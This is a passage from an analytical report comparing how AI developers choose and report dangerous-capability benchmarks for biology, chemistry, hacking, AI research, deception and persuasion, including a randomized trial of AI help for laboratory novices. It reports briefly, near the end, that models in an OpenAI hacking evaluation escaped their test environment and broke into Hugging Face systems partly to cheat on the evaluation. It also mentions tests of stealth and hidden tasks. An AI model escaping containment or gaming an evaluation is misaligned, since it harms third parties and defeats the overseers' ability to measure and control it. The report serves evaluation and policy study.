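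The final version, in August, dropped them. xAI still named the VCT, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench as its tests for misuse, and MASK and Anthropic's sycophancy test for loss of control. It set numerical limits only on the dishonesty rate on MASK and on the share of restricted questions written with SecureBio that Grok answered, which had to be less than 1 in 20. The Future of Life Institute (2025) read the framework the same way. xAI had therefore committed to four well-known capability tests without saying what score on any of them would change its decision.

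For Grok 4, the framework seems to have guided the choice of tests. All four tests were already in the February draft. This makes it less likely that xAI wrote the final framework to match tests it had already run, though it published the framework and the card on the same day. In the Grok 4.20 card, from April 2026, xAI also stated that it assessed dangerous capabilities "in accordance with" its framework.

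Later cards fit the framework less well. xAI ran three categories of LAB-Bench on Grok 4.1 in November 2025, although the framework then in force didn't mention LAB-Bench. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June names no benchmark and gives no numerical limit, saying only that xAI may use public and internal benchmarks. The Grok 4.6 card in August still included the VCT, WMDP and LAB-Bench, but its list of hacking tests no longer included Cybench, which xAI had named in December.

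Removing test names from its policy makes sense for a company whose tests keep saturating, because the company can then change tests without changing the policy. The removal also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when the company stops running a test.

Frameworks probably have more influence on which dangers companies test for than on which tests they choose. By METR's count, eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, while six cover automated AI research, so more companies have a reason to look for a biology test. This doesn't explain which biology test they choose. Most of the frameworks also cover hacking, but companies' hacking tests overlapped much less than their biology tests.

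### Weighing the explanations

The table sorts the evidence for six benchmarks. "Stated" means a developer gave the explanation as a reason or said it was following its framework. "Traced" means a document shows a link but no stated reason, and "timing" means only the dates fit. "No" means no evidence supports the explanation or the record goes against it.

| Benchmark | Free to download | Outside advice | Earlier use by a rival | Government use | Supplied by its maker | Safety framework |
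|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Stated | Stated, vaguely | Timing | No | No | Stated |
| LAB-Bench | Timing | Timing | Traced | Timing | No | No |
| Cybench | Stated | Timing | Timing | Traced | No | Stated |
| VCT | No | No | Timing | No | Traced | Stated |
| RE-Bench | Timing | Timing | No | No | No | No |
| BioLP-bench (xAI only) | Stated | Timing | No | No | No | Stated |

Every "stated" entry comes from xAI, which published its first card late and relied on outside tests more than its rivals did. xAI's reasons may not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those three have been clearer about why they changed or dropped a test. For example, OpenAI explained why it rewrote ProtocolQA, and Anthropic explained why Cybench was no longer informative enough.

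Timing alone can't show why a company adopted a test, because several explanations fit the same order of events. Suppose a company first reported Cybench in the summer of 2025. By then the test was free, outsiders had recommended it, and US AISI had run it on two rivals' models. Any of these could have led the company to use it, or its engineers could simply have read Stanford's paper and liked the tasks. A well-made test that fills a gap will appeal to governments and companies at about the same time, even if neither influences the other.

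Publication dates can also mislead, since some companies had the institutes' findings and the VCT questions before they were published. About six benchmarks and a similar number of companies are too few for statistics to help.

The evidence that direct supply led companies to adopt a test is the strongest, but it covers only the VCT. Free access probably made WMDP, LAB-Bench and Cybench easier to adopt, though it can't explain why companies passed over 3CB. Government use may have helped Cybench, and the best evidence for that is the 35% in xAI's draft. The evidence that outside advice influenced the leading companies is the weakest, because METR wrote its list for developers further behind and the Forum mostly described what its members were already doing.

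## Which risks got comparable evidence

The table gives a verdict for each of eight risks, using three degrees of sharing: in name, in content (same questions and answer format) and in full (also the same attempts and set-up). The last column also counts tests that one outside body ran on several companies' models.

| Risk | Closest thing to a shared test | Sharing between companies' cards | Can readers compare companies? |
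|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge and troubleshooting | Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), parts of LAB-Bench | In content, for some pairs of cards | Mostly, with SecureBio's own runs as a check |
| Chemistry | WMDP's chemistry questions | In content, but only Google and xAI | Hardly |
| Radiological and nuclear | None | None | No |
| Staged hacking | Cybench, then ExploitBench and ExploitGym | In content, with some tasks missing | Yes, through the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) task suite |
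| Realistic network attack | CyScenarioBench, AISI's simulated networks | None among the companies' own tests | Yes, through Irregular and AISI |
| AI research | MLE-bench, SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench | In name | Only indirectly, through METR's time horizon |
| Deception and sabotage | None | None | No |
| Persuasion | MakeMeSay | In name, and in different years | No |

Readers can't confirm from two companies' own system cards that both used the same test in full. The strongest comparisons all come from outside bodies that ran the same test for several companies or supplied it to them.

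### The surprising rows

Realistic network attack is among the risks with the most comparable evidence, although a simulated network is much harder to build than a set of questions. Irregular and AISI each ran their own scenarios on rival companies' models, so a test can give comparable results without being public, as long as one body controls it. The drawback is that few outsiders can check the test.

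Evidence on chemistry is weak for a different reason. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to concentrate on biology, even though WMDP's chemistry questions were free and easy to run. The grading sheets in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) suggest that this focus had not changed much by the spring of 2026. For Claude Opus 4.7, the only chemistry evidence they list is red teaming by two chemists. Outside trackers also had little recent data. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page, which picks one public benchmark for each dangerous capability, uses ChemBench for chemical weapons, and in a snapshot from about the spring of 2026 the best score was 13 months old.

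TakeOverBench has no entry for radiological or nuclear weapons. Google wrote open-ended questions covering these areas and had outsiders test them, but neither exercise produced a score that rivals could compare with their own. Much of the knowledge needed for a good nuclear test is secret. There is also less reason to want one, because a model can't supply fissile material or centrifuges. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls nuclear proliferation by far the most physically and institutionally difficult of the areas it covers. It adds that AI could still help a state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry.

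Evidence on AI research is hard to compare, even though several public benchmarks exist, because companies ran different subsets of them and relied on private tests of their own research work.

The tests in the deception row measure different things. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with four challenges on stealth and 11 on situational awareness. Anthropic's list for Opus 4.7 includes audits of the model's behaviour and tests of whether it can carry out a hidden task. Incidents can also matter more than any of these scores. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

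Persuasion results are also hard to compare. In a Google study with human participants, Gemini 3.1 Pro's best result on changing beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 against a non-AI baseline. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.7 could run influence campaigns in two made-up scenarios, one about suppressing votes and one about political polarisation. Nobody can convert one result into the other. Even scores on the same test, the codeword game MakeMeSay, are hard to compare. TakeOverBench lists 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while xAI reported 12% for Grok 4, a newer and stronger model. The most likely explanation is that the two models played against different opponents.

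### Severity or ease of testing

The severity of a risk only partly explains which tests companies shared. It explains biology well, since OpenAI and xAI both say they concentrate on it because the potential harm is so great. It explains the other rows less well, including nuclear weapons, which are as severe a harm as any in the table. Automated AI research and deception matter most to people who worry about losing control of AI, and both have poor evidence. Staged hacking tests, by contrast, were already common in 2025, when the leading companies judged that their models fell short of serious hacking risk. OpenAI (2026) did not place a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity until GPT-6 Astra.

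Ease of testing explains more of the table. A test is easy to share if its questions don't help an attacker and a computer can mark the answers. Hacking exercises meet both conditions, since they use staged targets and a computer can check whether the model found a hidden string. The VCT meets the second condition and, because access to it is restricted, nearly meets the first. Nuclear questions could help an attacker, and a computer can't mark tests of deception because that requires establishing what the model believed. Most studies of persuasion need human participants.

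But ease of testing isn't enough, as chemistry shows. MakeMeSay is another exception, since OpenAI stopped reporting it even though software can run and score the game. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found similar gaps when it checked nine benchmarks for safety, fairness and factual accuracy against seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The nine include WMDP, Cybench, MakeMeSay, a test of social bias called BBQ, and two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Most pairings of a model and a benchmark had no reported result. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, one of the refusal tests. Almost all the developers did report general capability benchmarks such as GPQA and SWE-bench Verified.

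Stanford HAI cautions that developers may still be doing this work, since they run internal evaluations and red teaming but seldom report the results on a common scale. It also says some of the difficulty is real, because a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinic. For dangerous capabilities, the count probably understates sharing, because the list leaves out the VCT and LAB-Bench, the most widely shared biology tests. The table also appears to show nothing for Grok 4.1, although the Future of Life Institute found both WMDP and Cybench in that model's card.

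The evidence seems to support both explanations. A company's view of a risk's severity seems to have decided whether it looked for a test at all, and ease of testing probably decided whether several companies could end up with the same one. Eight rows are too few to separate the two effects cleanly, and companies may also pay more attention to dangers they can measure.

Tests that are easy to mark have a drawback. CSIS notes that AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. If so, the most widely shared tests will tend to cover the skills that improve fastest, and those tests will saturate soonest.

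### Written tests and laboratory work

The comparable evidence in biology strongly supports the finding that, since 2025, flagship models from several companies have answered written virology questions better than expert virologists. The scores are much less useful for judging which company's model is more dangerous, because all of the models beat the experts. Above that level, differences in safeguards may matter more. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers, which combine safeguards in the model with filters around it, refuse over 90%. SecureBio tested Sol before release with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, which may explain part of the gap.

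A high score on a written test also doesn't show that a model can help an untrained person in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested for such help in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use.

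The AI group could use any current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The team chose these models partly for their scores on the VCT, ProtocolQA and cloning questions, so the trial comes close to directly testing what the shared benchmarks predict.

Five tasks together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

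The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and the largest gap was in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), which fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the real effect could be a slight hindrance or more than a doubling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the group that ran the trial, describes a positive trend that wasn't statistically significant.

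Novices gain much more from AI when the work is entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices several models from the same generation and up to 13 hours for written and computer-based problems. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that the 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI. CSIS describes another study, in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus.

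Even on computer-based tasks, novices did not get the full benefit of the models' abilities. In the 13-hour study, models working alone often beat novices who had access to them. A benchmark score measures how well a model answers precise questions written by experts, but a novice has to know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

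#### Limits of the trial

The trial's main weakness is its small number of successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

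The trial also used old models. Participants started with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks. GPT-6 Astra has since scored well above o3 on the VCT, but the trial can't show whether such newer models are more useful in the lab.

Other limits could push the result either way. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than real ones, so a real novice would find the work harder. A determined attacker might practise with the models for longer than the participants, who had four hours of AI training. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, helped fund the trial, had a representative on its advisory board and advised on the design, but Hong and colleagues write that funders had no authority over it. The trial tested only novices, and more capable groups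 may gain in other ways. CSIS reports that in August 2026 expert researchers used specialised models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the nearly 300 they tested worked.

#### Why companies keep using written tests

No company ran a controlled trial with people on the flagship model that the Future of Life Institute assessed in 2026. Anthropic had run two on Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly earlier model. In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who ran the laboratory trial argued that careful trials don't fit commercial release schedules. Companies usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. The author thought the main barrier to more trials was a shortage of skilled people, especially those who can run the operations.

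Money seems to matter less. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks can be rerun on every new model, but this advantage is reduced because models beat most of them within months. The post proposed large trials about twice a year, each covering several companies' models, with benchmarks used between trials. This would work only for models whose safeguards a company can tighten after release, which rules out models that anyone can download.

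The gap between test and practice is probably narrower in hacking, because the whole attack takes place on computers and requires no lab skills or reagents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, partly to help them cheat on the evaluation. Real targets can still have defenders, which many staged tests lack.

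### Shared tests or in-house tests

The best argument for shared tests is that outsiders can catch mistakes. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 on part of RE-Bench, where METR had already got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24, so the gap between the two testers' results was about ten times the apparent gain between the two models. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. If Anthropic had used a private suite, nobody outside would have known that a different set-up could get so much more from the model.

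Sharing a test doesn't guarantee comparable scores. Google first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts.

Developers who prefer their own tests can argue that these tests fit safety decisions better and keep the questions private. A safety decision depends on a particular route to harm. CSIS recommends that an evaluation specify who the attacker is, what they already have, which obstacle the model removes and which remain, but a general benchmark leaves most of this out. For example, GPT-5.5 beat expert baselines on some knowledge tests, but OpenAI kept it below Critical for biology because it fell short on tests closer to independent laboratory work and biological design. Private questions are also less likely to reach training data, although companies have found flaws and leaks in private tests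 too.

The argument that private tests fit the danger better is strongest in AI research, where the danger lies in a company's own work, and weaker in biology, where an attacker faces the same obstacles whichever model they use. Outsiders also can't judge whether a private test fits the danger, and the company chooses both the test and the pass mark.

Several companies run a shared test for the public and a private one for their own decisions. Where the two conflict, an outside evaluator can keep its questions secret and use them to test every company's models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for instance, draws on two years of the institute's own testing. How well this works depends on the evaluator's independence and access. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted that some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed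 that some external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

### Whether the results support the conclusions

Some critics object to the way companies interpret their results, whoever wrote the tests. They argue that the 2025 reports mostly failed to explain why the scores showed that a model was safe:

- OpenAI wrote that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. o3 matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests, and OpenAI didn't explain what kept it below the High threshold.
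- OpenAI ruled out serious hacking ability partly because its models couldn't do well enough on professional-level exercises. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI gave no score that would have counted as enough.
- Anthropic said of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its LAB-Bench test was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that the models were below the threshold on the same test, without mentioning the earlier statement.

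The criticism is mostly fair. Reed and colleagues found the same gap in the biology reports, and a year later the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that companies still rarely put numbers on their thresholds.

Developers have partial answers. OpenAI describes its tests of AI research ability as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had reached its threshold for known weapons, and it required strong safeguards anyway. A company that adds safeguards when the evidence is unclear no longer needs the scores to show that its model is harmless. One argument for setting the bar high is that models do better on tests than in practice, and the laboratory trial gives this some support for novices in biology.

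These answers don't help readers judge a company's claim that its model has not reached a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research partly on the judgement of the executive responsible for its safety framework, who had observed how staff used the model. Readers could not use a rival's score on Anthropic's task-based tests to check whether that was right, because Anthropic no longer used those tests to make the decision.
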